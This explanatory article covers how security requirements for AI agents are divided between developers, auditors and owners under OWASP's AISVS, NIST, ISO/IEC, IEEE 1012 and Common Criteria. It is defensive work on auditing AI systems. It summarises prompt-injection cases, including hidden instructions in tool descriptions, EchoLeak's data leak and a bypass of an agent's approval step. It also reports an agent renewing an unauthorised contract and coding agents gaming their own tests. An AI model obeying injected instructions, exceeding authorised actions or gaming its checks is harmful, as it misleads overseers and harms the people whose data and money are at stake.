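# How Security Requirements for AI Systems Are Divided Between Developers and Auditors

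## What does it mean to assign a security requirement to a developer, an auditor or both?

Security standards for AI systems consist of requirements, which are testable statements of what must be true of a system for it to resist a given attack or misuse. The developer builds the AI system or component and has to make it meet each requirement. The auditor examines the evidence and judges whether it does. Sometimes one company does both jobs.

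The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a public list of 191 requirements from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. A working draft, which survives in a partly Japanese edition titled *人工知能セキュリティ検証標準 (AISVS)*, labelled each requirement D for the developer, V for the verifier or auditor, or D/V for both. Labels like these leave much unspecified, because a company can be responsible for a requirement in several ways.

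### One requirement, its control and its evidence

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can look up a record, send an email or pay an invoice. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A sensible requirement for an agent would be to verify that the system authorises every tool call before the call runs. Amazon Web Services' *Secure agent tool usage* recommends almost exactly this, with a check that also covers the identity of the agent and of the user behind it.

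OWASP's draft chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, is stricter about what may make access decisions. Every decision must be made by application logic or a policy engine, "never by the AI model itself", and model output such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not override the check. This is presumably because an attacker who can manipulate a model into making a call can probably also manipulate it into approving that call.

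The requirement states what must be true, but not how to achieve it. A control is the technical or organisational measure that fulfils the requirement. One example from AWS is a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks every request against written policies. The gateway refuses requests by default, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. A policy might let clinicians reschedule appointments, but only for their own patients. A person approving each call by hand would also fulfil the requirement, but too slowly for most businesses.

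Evidence is whatever lets someone judge whether the control exists and works, such as records, test results, configurations and observations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts the ways of gathering it into examining, interviewing and testing. For the gateway, an auditor could read the policy files, ask the engineers who is able to change them, and then make the agent attempt a forbidden call. Logs are also evidence, but a log that held only the words "call allowed" would show little more than that the gateway was switched on. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends evidence that connects the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. OWASP's draft chapter adds the version of the policy that applied.

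### Five tasks behind the word "responsible"

A label beside the tool-call requirement could refer to any of five tasks.

| Task | What it involves for the tool-call requirement | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirement | Deciding that every call needs authorisation, and what counts as authorised | A standards body for the general text; the system's owner for the details |
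| Implementing the control | Building the gateway and its policies | The developer |
| Producing evidence | Keeping logs, exporting configurations, running tests | Mostly the developer; the auditor for its own tests |
| Examining the evidence | Judging whether every call really passes through the gateway | The auditor |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Deciding to run the agent despite what the gateway cannot stop | A senior official or executive of the organisation that runs it |

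For US federal systems, NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) assigns security tasks to named roles. The system owner defines the security requirements. Administrators implement the controls and record any difference between the plan and what they built. A control assessor plans the assessment, carries it out and writes the report. An authorizing official then decides whether the system may operate. That official can delegate most duties to a representative, but not the acceptance of risk. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly defines this official as the person with authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk.

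Writing the requirement is the task that people most easily overlook, because a published standard seems to have done it already. But OWASP can only write the general text, since it doesn't know which tools a particular company's invoice agent should use. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so a gateway with only those two rules would allow the payment. The developer would have built the control correctly, the logs would be complete, and an auditor could reasonably mark the requirement as met. Yet the company would have a new contract that nobody meant to authorise. The fault would lie in how the owner defined "authorised", and neither a D nor a V refers to the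 owner.

Producing evidence is the task most likely to be assigned to the wrong party. The developer has to supply much of the evidence, since only the developer has the logs and configurations from before the auditor arrived, but problems arise when the developer supplies all of it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) examine the extreme case, in which a coding agent writes a program, writes the tests, fixes its own failures and reports that the program is ready. They give three reasons why passing those tests is weak evidence. The agent can optimise for passing the tests without meeting the intent behind them. The program and the tests may rest on the same misreading of the specification, so that the program passes even though both are wrong. And even a builder that has read the specification correctly tests only what it thought of. Under their rule, a builder's tests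 never count as evidence by themselves. The second and third reasons apply equally to a careful human team, because they don't depend on the builder optimising against its tests.

Neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for accepting risk. An auditor might report that the gateway blocked every forbidden call in the test and that two older tools bypass it. Whether to launch anyway is a business decision, and whoever makes it is accountable for the consequences. Sion and April also leave this decision to a human, who approves in advance what the evidence must demonstrate.

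Under NIST's allocation, the owner of the information or the system selects the assessor, which could create a conflict of interest. As a safeguard, the authorizing official sets how independent the assessor must be and approves the assessment plan.

### Four meanings of "both"

When a standard assigns a requirement to both the developer and the auditor, the assignment can be read in four ways, which involve very different amounts of checking.

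Assigning a requirement to both can mean that they share the work. OpenAI describes such a split for agents that run on a provider's platform. The provider secures the service, keeps customers apart and protects any credentials it stores, while the customer decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach and when a person must approve an action. This arrangement is sensible between two builders but bad between a developer and an auditor, because an auditor who wrote half of the gateway's policies would later be grading them. Sion and April therefore bar their verifier from repairing the faults it finds, since a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder, with a builder's incentives.

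"Both" can also mean that the developer implements the requirement and the auditor checks it, which produces one control and one outside judgement of that control. This is probably the most natural reading of the AISVS, where every requirement begins with "Verify that" but someone must implement the control before it can be verified.

The developer and the auditor can also test separately, with the developer testing the gateway before release and the auditor designing its own tests. In Sion and April's framework, the verifier writes its first set of tests from the specification and the program's public interface, and freezes them before it sees any code, so that the builder's reading of the specification cannot influence them. Two sets of tests cost more than one, and the extra cost is worthwhile only if the two sets miss different flaws.

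The loosest meaning of "both" is that either the developer or the auditor may check the requirement. NIST describes its control assessor as "internal or independent", and allows a low-impact system's own security officer to act as the assessor. Under this reading, a requirement can pass without any outsider checking it. A customer who saw D/V beside the tool-call requirement and assumed separate testing could buy an agent that only its maker had examined.

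### Who counts as an outsider

The international vocabulary for these relationships comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment.

In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses something it provides, as when the agent's developer tests its own gateway. The assessment is still first-party if the developer brings in a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control.

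A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in what is being assessed, such as a hospital that tests a scheduling agent before buying it. ISO/IEC also include organisations that represent users, such as consumer groups and regulators that enforce product laws on consumers' behalf.

In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no stake in the system as a user. A security laboratory that neither sells the agent nor plans to use it would qualify, as long as the developer does not control the laboratory's work.

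ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. They treat impartiality, which means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate property. A laboratory could therefore be independent in ISO/IEC's sense and still have a reason to be lenient with a client it hopes to keep.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who build critical software draw finer distinctions. A 1993 National Academies Press review of Space Shuttle software describes independence as the most misunderstood feature of independent verification and validation, the practice of having a separate team check software throughout its development. IEEE Std 1012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, divides independence into three parts. The definitions below come from the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005). The current edition, IEEE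 (2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or first check that a shared tool does not hide errors. For the tool-call gateway, the auditor would write new attacks instead of rerunning the developer's scripts.

Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report without needing the developers' approval. An auditor with this independence could decide to test the refund tool in the week before launch and send the result to senior management and the developers at the same time.

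Financial independence means the developers do not control the auditors' budget. If the gateway falls behind schedule, the project manager cannot cancel half of the audit to pay for extra programmers.

NASA applies all three kinds of independence to its most important projects. According to NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, the checkers have a separate chain of command and budget, did not help develop the software, and cannot belong to a company associated with the developer.

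Most organisations have less than this, and IEEE's 2004 edition grades five common arrangements:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The lead contractor oversees both development and checking, with separate staff and budget for the checking | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
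| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff do the checking, preferably not the people who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff check mainly that colleagues followed procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE does not treat the top row as best for everyone. Regulations generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people. Integrated checkers give up some of their fresh viewpoint to provide quick feedback. Internal checkers have the advantage of already knowing the software, but they can miss the same errors as the developers because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid them. This is called a common-cause failure, where one flaw defeats two checks that were supposed to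 be separate.

Sion and April apply the three parts of independence to AI agents that check other agents' work. The verifying agent should not see the builder's conversation or reasoning, the builder's software should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's objective should not depend on the builder's success. The last condition replaces financial independence, since an agent has no budget to protect.

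### Why AI systems strain this division

AI systems face some attacks that ordinary software does not. Three come up throughout AI security standards:

- Prompt injection hides instructions in the text or data a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker.
- Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, in order to plant a backdoor or degrade its behaviour.
- Theft of model weights means copying the numbers that training produced, which lets the thief run the model without the owner's safeguards.

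Prompt injection bears most directly on tool calls. OWASP (2025) cites a real example in the introduction to its list of the top ten risks for agents, an attack called EchoLeak in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant quietly leak data.

The division of labour described so far assumes that an auditor can examine a system, reach a verdict and rely on it for a while. That assumption is weaker for AI systems, partly because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. OpenAI also notes that agents may take actions their developers did not anticipate. Suppose that a malicious email causes an agent to make a harmful payment once in every 1,000 runs. An auditor who tries the email 100 times will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905). The auditor would need about 3,000 runs without a harmful payment to be 95% confident that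 the true rate is below one in 1,000. Those runs would test only this one email, and an attacker could write a different one.

A gateway outside the model removes part of this difficulty. Its rules give the same result every time, so an auditor can check them much like ordinary software. It is still uncertain which permitted calls the model will make, and in what combination. OWASP's draft chapter has a separate group of requirements for actions that are "technically authorized but unintended", including checks for side effects after each action. The evidence for meeting those requirements will have to be statistical, and someone other than the auditor must decide how many failures are tolerable, because that is a decision about risk.

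A company can also switch to a newer model after the audit without changing the gateway's code, and the agent may then choose different tools or be manipulated by different emails. The auditor's findings about the agent's behaviour might no longer hold, though most of the findings about the gateway would. NIST has the authorizing official decide whether a significant change requires a new authorisation, and OpenAI advises companies to write down in advance what should trigger a new review. Both measures work only if the people in charge learn that the model has changed.

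They may not learn of it promptly, because responsibility for one system is often split among several companies. One trains the model, another builds the application and writes the gateway's policies, and a customer grants access to its own data. An auditor checking whether the agent still behaves as it did in testing may need logs from the application's builder and a history of model updates from the model's provider. Both companies are developers, so a single D beside the requirement does not show which of them must give the auditor which records.

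## How did OWASP's AI security standard label its requirements, and what became of the labels?

OWASP used the D, V and D/V labels for only part of the AISVS drafting process. By April 2026 the main requirement tables no longer had them. OWASP's overview of the finished version 1.0 describes a level for each requirement but no role, and gives no reason for the change.

### The web standard behind the AISVS

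OWASP modelled the AISVS on its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications, now at version 5.0.0. According to OWASP, the ASVS gives testers a basis for checking an application's technical controls and developers a list of requirements to build to. Each requirement's wording therefore has to work for both groups. Yardeni (2026), in *What's new in ASVS v5*, adds that people use the list for code reviews, developer training and purchasing decisions.

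The AI standard is much younger. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its public repository to May 2025. OWASP then intended the checklist to cover ethical considerations as well as security, and the first category was training data governance and bias management. The first chapter of version 1.0 covers the integrity and traceability of training data instead. OWASP now leaves governance to other frameworks, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It also leaves ordinary web security to the ASVS, so a company with an AI product should apply both standards.

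The AISVS also became much shorter. The project leaders, Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues (2026), advertised more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters for a conference talk on 25 June 2026. By 12 July a software catalogue entry, SourcePulse's *AISVS by OWASP*, gave the total as 191, and version 1.0 has 12 chapters. The cut of more than half may have been less sudden than those dates suggest, since speakers often write their abstracts months ahead. Some of the cutting was probably consolidation. One revision removed twelve requirements about logs or other records from six chapters, and the standard has a separate chapter on logging.

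### One sentence for two readers

OWASP gives this requirement as an example from version 1.0:

> Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule.

The credentials are digital keys that an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. Replacing them regularly limits how long a stolen key works.

This requirement, like every other in the standard, implies both a builder and a checker, but it names neither. OWASP wants every requirement to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable", which covers both jobs. In the draft's preface, the project ruled out any guidance that nobody could objectively confirm through testing, inspection or audit.

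Other security manuals divide the work in the same way. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a paper on code written by AI, uses a manual that relates its requirements to the ASVS. The organisation decides which requirements apply to an application, an engineer implements them, and later steps in development check that they are present and met. The paper also warns that failing to detect a weakness does not show that the requirements were met. For example, an auditor whose scan of the agent's code finds nothing still doesn't know whether the agent's credentials are rotated.

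Each requirement also has a verification level:

| Level | What it covers | Where OWASP would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline controls | Every AI application, including low-risk internal tools |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries |

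OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The level does not determine who checks the system. A power company could check its own system against Level 3, and a small business could pay a laboratory to check a chatbot against Level 1.

### What the Role column meant

The draft preface described a table with columns for each requirement's number, text, level and role. OWASP defined the role only as "who is responsible" and didn't explain which part of the work each party was responsible for, so D/V could have any of the four meanings of "both" described earlier.

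The letters also didn't distinguish between many of the draft's intended readers. Its frontispiece (*口絵*) listed nine groups: data scientists, engineers who run machine-learning systems, software architects, developers, testers, security professionals, tool vendors, regulators and consumers. A data scientist who selects training examples and an engineer who runs the servers would presumably both be labeled D, while a consumer would have no letter.

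One part of the draft shows how OWASP applied the labels. *付録 C* ("Appendix C") contains 30 requirements for companies whose programmers use AI coding tools. It still had its Role column in June 2026, in the unofficial Japanese edition. The labels fall into a strikingly regular pattern:

| Level | D | V | D/V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Anyone who knew a requirement's level could fill in its role without reading the requirement. There are about 30 million ways to distribute ten Ds among 30 requirements, and only one puts every D at Level 2. The drafters must have been following a rule or template, knowingly or not.

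It is hard to see why this rule leaves the auditor out at Level 2, the level OWASP recommends for most production systems. An auditor could be involved at Level 3 because the stakes are high and at Level 1 because the requirements are easy to check, but neither reason explains the omission at Level 2.

The rule looks even odder when applied to individual requirements. One Level 1 item in the appendix, labelled D/V, is that "autonomous agents cannot approve, merge, sign, or deploy artifacts that they have generated". The Level 2 item that follows, labelled D, requires permissions that stop an AI system from promoting its own work from one environment to another, such as from a test server to the live product. Yet an auditor could check both in much the same way, by reading the permissions and then having an agent try to push its own code through.

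Another Level 2 item requires automated scanners to examine every proposed change that contains AI-generated code and to block the change if they find a serious flaw. This item is also labeled D, even though an auditor could easily test it by submitting a deliberately flawed change and checking whether the scanners block it.

No requirement in the appendix has a V by itself, which makes sense because someone has to fix the problems a test finds, even if only an outsider can run it. In this appendix, the Role column added no information to the Level column. The appendix covers coding tools and may not be typical of the main chapters, where OWASP could have assigned the letters with more care.

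### When the labels went, and possible reasons

On 25 March 2026, the Japanese edition still had the preface that defined the Role column. By April, the requirement tables in the English files had columns only for the number, description and level, and the same was true in June. OWASP had therefore removed the labels from the main chapters by April, and possibly well before, since the translation may have lagged behind the original. Appendix C still had its labels in the Japanese edition in June, but it is unclear whether version 1.0 kept them.

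OWASP stated no reason for removing the letters, so any explanation is inference. The most plausible one is that the letters were redundant, since each requirement already implies someone to build it and someone to check it. OWASP may also have wanted the tables to match those of the ASVS, which has no role labels. Or someone may have noticed the pattern in the letters and decided they weren't worth maintaining.

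The large cut in the number of requirements is a weaker explanation for the letters' removal, because the project leaders were still advertising more than 400 requirements in June, at least two months after the letters had gone from the main tables. OWASP's decision to leave governance to other frameworks doesn't explain much either. The draft preface defined the Role column on the same page that excluded governance, even though deciding who does what is arguably a matter of governance.

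OWASP now offers a companion wiki that describes, for each of the 191 requirements, the attacks it defends against, the steps an auditor could take to check it, the evidence to collect and the shortcomings of existing tools. This guidance is probably more useful to an auditor than a V label, but it still doesn't specify whom a company should put in charge.

### Six requirements, sorted by who acts and who checks

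The table sorts six requirements by hand to show what a single letter can and cannot convey. The assignments are an interpretation of the requirements, not OWASP's own. One of the six is the credential requirement above. Three more appear in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a description of version 1.0 by Beard, a consultant at LRQA, which sells security assessments and so benefits if the standard is widely adopted. The other two, on training data and on changes of model, come from the version 1.0 files as they stood in June 2026, and OWASP may have reworded them before release.

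| Requirement, in short | Who must act | Who can check | What one letter would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an up-to-date inventory of every source of training data | The company that trained the model, and any company that trained it further | An auditor with access to those companies' records | Which of the companies D refers to |
| Repeat the security evaluation when the provider changes the model | The model's provider announces the change; the application's builder repeats the tests | An auditor who can compare the dates of changes and tests | That one developer depends on another |
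| Screen tool responses for hidden instructions before the model reads them | The application's builder | The builder, a customer or an auditor, using a test tool that returns hidden instructions | Who decides how many misses are acceptable |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | The builder makes the approval step; the customer decides which actions count and who approves them | An auditor who tries to bypass the step and reviews past approvals | The customer |
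| Rotate the agent's credentials on a defined schedule | Whoever runs the agent | Anyone who can see the schedule and the rotation records | That the operator may not be the developer |
| Provide a kill switch, a manual way to stop the system at once | The builder installs it; the operator's staff must be ready to use it | An auditor who watches a drill | The staff on duty |

Credential rotation comes closest to fitting a single letter, because one party can do the work and almost anyone can read the records. But the builder of an agent may hand it to a customer to run, and then the D would refer to the wrong company. The requirement also sets no interval for rotation. A company that replaced its keys every ten years would technically pass, so someone has to choose a sensible interval before the audit.

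Screening tool responses, which the standard covers in its chapter on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), raises a similar problem. MCP is a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools. An unsigned blog post on the April draft, *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), describes an experiment in which the security company Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description. Users couldn't see the instructions, but the model processed them. A malicious tool can also hide instructions in the data it returns, so the application has to treat every response as suspect.

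The blog post criticizes the draft for asking developers to screen inputs for prompt injection without specifying a detection rate. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious responses and an attacker sends 50 different ones. If each has an independent chance of getting through, at least one will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). One auditor might pass this filter because 95% sounds high, while another might fail it because a determined attacker would very likely beat it. In the talk *OWASP AISVS*, Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, presents the standard as a set of requirements that people can evaluate consistently. Auditors would need a shared pass mark to evaluate this requirement consistently, but neither D nor V makes anyone responsible for setting one.

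Human approval is harder still, because the builder can make the system pause before a large payment, but only the customer knows what counts as large and which employee should decide. Checking the approval step also takes skill. The same blog post describes how researchers at PromptArmor bypassed the one in Snowflake's Cortex agent in March 2026, two days after its release. They hid instructions in the introductory file of a software repository, and the agent ran a command that should have needed approval because the approval system didn't inspect code nested inside part of the command. An auditor who had only confirmed that an approval step existed would have passed the agent. Snowflake fixed the flaw.

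For training data and model changes, the difficulty is again that the model's provider and the application's builder are both developers. The blog post estimates that many teams control perhaps 10% of what the standard covers, because they rent a model over the internet and cannot inspect its training data or weights. That figure is only a rough guess, but the complaint is fair, because a company that rents its model can ask for an inventory of the training data but cannot compile one. The blog post proposes separate lists for "controls you implement" and "controls your provider must implement".

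### Were the labels worth keeping?

The best argument for role labels is that duties without an owner tend to go undone, and anyone assigning a label must at least ask who is responsible. One example is the requirement to repeat the security evaluation after a change of model. The model's provider might assume that its customers will run their own tests, while the customers assume that the provider tested the new version thoroughly. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they leave the application untested.

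Labels could also make contracts clearer. OWASP suggests that buyers cite specific requirements when they evaluate AI vendors. A Role column would let a hospital buying a scheduling agent copy the D requirements into its contract with the supplier and the V requirements into its contract with an auditor.

The labels in Appendix C would have disappointed the hospital. Twenty of the 30 requirements are labeled D/V, so they would have gone into both contracts with no indication of how to divide the work. The other ten would have gone only into the supplier's contract, and the auditor might reasonably have concluded that it didn't need to look at them. The supplier would then have certified its own work on those ten, even though an outsider could easily test some of them.

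The argument for dropping the labels starts from this weakness. If every requirement needs someone to build it and someone to check it, every row should be labeled D/V, and the column adds no information. Varying the labels is worse if readers take a D to mean that nobody else needs to check the requirement.

A standard can avoid this by describing the two jobs separately. Common Criteria, an older international standard for evaluating product security, does this with separate instructions for developers and evaluators. OWASP has its own, more detailed scheme for SAMM, a project that helps organisations improve how they build secure software. *SAMM to Assignments* names one lead for each activity, which makes it clear who is in charge. It also lists the other people with a stake in the activity and gives a short rationale. For supplier security, the lead is the team that manages vendors,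 with advice from the people responsible for regulatory compliance and for product security strategy.

The SAMM approach would suit the AISVS better than the letters did, but OWASP could fill in only part of it. Whether a hospital, its software supplier or a cloud company rotates an agent's credentials depends on what they have agreed, which may differ from one customer to the next. OWASP was probably right to remove the letters, but a company that adopts version 1.0 as it stands has to assign owners to the 191 requirements itself.

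A company that does this should record the standard's version as well as each requirement's number. In an earlier draft, the credential requirement was 9.4.4, and 9.4.3 covered the contents of audit logs. OWASP recommends the full form v1.0-C9.4.3 for this reason, and treats a number without a version as a reference to the latest text. A contract that cited only C9.4.3 could give the supplier a different duty after the next revision.

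### Who stands behind a claim of compliance

The V never referred to an official inspector, because OWASP does not certify products or services. It warns that any vendor claiming an "OWASP certification" is mistaken. OWASP has repeated this position for individual standards, saying that it certifies no vendors, verifiers or software. *監査と認証* ("Audit and Certification") does so for version 4.0 of the ASVS, *Assessment and Certification* for a standard for software supply chains, and a chapter of the same name for an earlier standard for applications built on language models.

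Other organisations may sell assessments against OWASP's standards, provided they don't claim its official approval. NCC Group's *Improving your application security with the OWASP ASVS* describes two schemes based on the ASVS. CREST, an industry body for security testers, launched one with OWASP so that buyers could require software suppliers to pass a test. The App Defense Alliance, whose founding members include Google, created the other to assess cloud applications.

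A claim that a product "meets AISVS Level 2" could therefore come from an experienced laboratory or from the product's own marketing department. A buyer would need to ask who checked the product and what they could see. For the ASVS, OWASP recommends an "open book" review, particularly at Levels 2 and 3. The verifier should be able to talk to the architects and developers, read the project documents and source code, and log in to a test system with at least one account per type of user. Even an outside verifier depends on the developer for this access.

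## How do older security standards split the work?

Two older standards separate building from checking, but neither assigns a whole requirement to one party. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems, gives the developer and the evaluator separate instructions within each requirement. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, lists the developer's tests and independent checks in separate entries.

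### Common Criteria puts letters on sentences

Many buyers can't judge a product's security themselves and don't want to take the developer's word for it. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) explains that Common Criteria lets them order an evaluation instead. Persson works for atsec, a company that performs such evaluations.

Each evaluation is based on a security target, a document in which the developer and the evaluator agree on the product's exact security properties and the scope of the work. It contains functional requirements for what the product must do, such as refusing unauthorised users, and assurance requirements for what people must do to justify confidence that the product does it.

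In Common Criteria, assurance requirements come in graded versions called components. Each component consists of short numbered sentences, and each number ends in D, C or E. D sentences state what the developer must do, C sentences state what the evidence must contain and how it must be presented, and E sentences state what the evaluator must do. OWASP's draft used letters in much the same way, but in Common Criteria each letter applies to a single sentence, and a typical component has all three.

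Suppose that the maker of the tool-call gateway described earlier wants a certificate for it. Three components would cover most of the testing:

| Component | Developer's action (D) | Evidence (C) | Evaluator's action (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE_FUN.1, developer testing | Test the security functions and hand over the records | Test plans, expected results and actual results, which must be consistent | Confirm that the records meet the C sentences |
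| ATE_IND.2, independent testing | Hand over the product | A product fit for testing, plus resources equivalent to those the developer used | Rerun a sample of the developer's tests, then test some of the security functions independently |
| AVA_VAN.2, vulnerability analysis | Hand over the product | A product fit for testing | Search public sources for known weaknesses, analyse the design for others, and try to break in |

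Under ATE_FUN.1, the developer would describe each test, such as an agent trying to move another clinician's appointment, and record that the gateway refused as expected. The evaluator only has to read these records. A developer could pass this component with tidy but false records.

ATE_IND.2 makes that much harder. If the developer reported a refusal, the evaluator should see the same refusal when rerunning the test. But rerunning the developer's tests also repeats the developer's blind spots, so the evaluator must design some new tests. A sensible evaluator would focus these on whatever the developer tested least.

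For AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator works mostly alone, using the product and the design documents that the developer has supplied under other components. Before version 3 of Common Criteria, the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis relied instead on the developer's own search for weaknesses.

Each AVA_VAN grade also sets a pass mark by specifying the strength of attacker that the product must withstand, from "Basic" at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 to "High" at AVA_VAN.5. The evaluator rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A gateway can pass AVA_VAN.2 even if a well-equipped attacker could defeat it. OWASP's requirement to screen tool responses has no comparable threshold. The scale would need some adapting for AI because it is better suited to attacks that work reliably than to attacks that succeed once in 1,000 attempts.

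Common Criteria bundles its components into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The table shows which grade of each component a level includes, as Persson reproduces them from the standard:

| Component family | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing (ATE_FUN) | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
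| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

At EAL1, the lowest level, the evaluator must test and attack the product, even though the developer doesn't have to provide any test records. The developer must also test the product from EAL2 up, and by EAL7 the evaluator must rerun all of the developer's tests. The evaluator has work at every level, whereas the role labels in OWASP's Appendix C omitted the auditor at Level 2.

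### The evaluator's rulebook and the authority above the evaluator

Two laboratories could easily disagree about what it takes to "test some of the security functions". A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, reduces such disagreement by defining the minimum actions an evaluator must perform. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2008) left out certain high-assurance components because no generally agreed guidance existed for them.

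Common Criteria's rulebook for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017), is 430 pages long. Its instructions for independent testing start with basic steps, such as checking that the product on the test bench is set up as the security target describes. The evaluator gives each E sentence a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and the product passes only if every verdict is a pass. During the evaluation, the evaluator can write observation reports to raise problems or ask for clarification, and at the end writes a technical report on the whole evaluation.

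That report goes to a certifying authority, because the laboratory can't award the certificate itself. The authority is usually a government agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It supervises the laboratories, reviews their reports and decides whether to issue certificates. Because it sees several laboratories' work, it has a fair chance of noticing when one is unusually lenient. Government organisations from 12 countries also contributed to the 2017 methodology.

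The authority leaves the buyer to decide whether to accept the risk. A certificate confirms that the gateway met its security target, but the target may not cover the threats that matter to the buyer, because the developer has a large say in what it includes. Persson advises developers to include the functions their customers need, but warns that any nice-to-have feature they add must be good enough to pass. A developer with a weak feature therefore has a reason to leave it out of the target, and a buyer who reads only the certificate might not notice.

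### SP 800-53 separates people from machines

Common Criteria evaluates a product, while SP 800-53 covers a working system and the organisation around it. US federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 catalogue for their information systems, and NIST (2020) encourages state governments and private companies to use it too. NIST calls each entry a control, although many are instructions that read like requirements.

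Older revisions of NIST's catalogue of security controls named the responsible party, either the organisation or the information system, in the text of each control. The fifth revision removed that wording so that each control would describe an outcome, according to NIST's announcement of the revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. OWASP later made a similar change to its role labels.

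NIST kept the information about who implements each control in an appendix, in a column headed "implemented by". An O means that people in the organisation normally implement the control by nontechnical means, and an S means that the system normally does so by technical means. O/S means that either or both can implement it. For example, disabling old accounts is marked S, and reviewing users' privileges is marked O. NIST describes these letters as "notional" and lets organisations implement controls in other ways.

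The column looks like OWASP's Role column, but it is no help in telling a developer from an auditor. All of these entries have an O:

| Entry | Who does the work | What the work is |
|---|---|---|
| SA-11, developer testing and evaluation | The developer | Plan and run tests, produce evidence, correct the flaws found |
| SA-11(3), independent verification of assessment plans and evidence | An independent agent | Verify that the developer carried out its plan properly, and verify the evidence |
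| CA-2, control assessments | An assessor chosen by the organisation | Judge whether the system's controls work as intended |
| CA-2(1), independent assessors | An assessor with no conflict of interest | Carry out the CA-2 assessment |

The shared O is reasonable because the organisation that owns the system has to arrange all of this work. Under SA-11, the organisation must "require the developer" to test. In practice, it does this through a contract, and NIST expects the contract to specify what evidence the organisation will accept.

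If a federal hospital bought the tool-call gateway, SA-11 would require the supplier to test it and fix any flaws. Under SA-11(3), an outsider would check that the supplier ran the tests it had planned and that the results support its conclusions. The hospital would have to make sure that this outsider had enough information, or the authority to obtain it. Under CA-2(1), an independent assessor would then examine the gateway as installed at the hospital, with the hospital's own policies. If two of the hospital's old scheduling tools bypassed the gateway, only this last assessment would be likely to find them, because the supplier would never have seen them.

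NIST allows an independent assessor to come from another part of the organisation being assessed, provided the assessor doesn't judge its own work or advocate for the organisation that hired it. The authorizing official decides how much independence is enough.

NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, one of its standard selections of controls, includes SA-11 and CA-2(1) but not SA-11(3). A hospital following it would have a tested product and an independently assessed system, but nobody independent would have to check the supplier's test evidence unless the hospital added SA-11(3).

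An organisation can also use the two standards together. Under CA-2(3), it may reuse another body's results, and NIST gives accredited Common Criteria laboratories as an example. The hospital could accept a laboratory's findings on the gateway and have its own assessor focus on the installation.

NIST (2025) released version 5.2.0 of the catalogue in August 2025, with changes on software updates and developer testing. National Law Review's *NIST Updates Controls on Secure + Reliable Patches* (2025) reported that one aim of the draft was to clarify the division of responsibilities between organisations and developers.

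### The AI overlays have not changed the split so far

An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST began a project in 2025 to write overlays for AI, covering generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. The overlays are optional.

By late 2026 the project had a new name but no public draft of any overlay. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* that President Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 adopting the term "super intelligence". The order has federal agencies use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". When NIST renamed the project on 20 October, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed an outline from January as the newest document.

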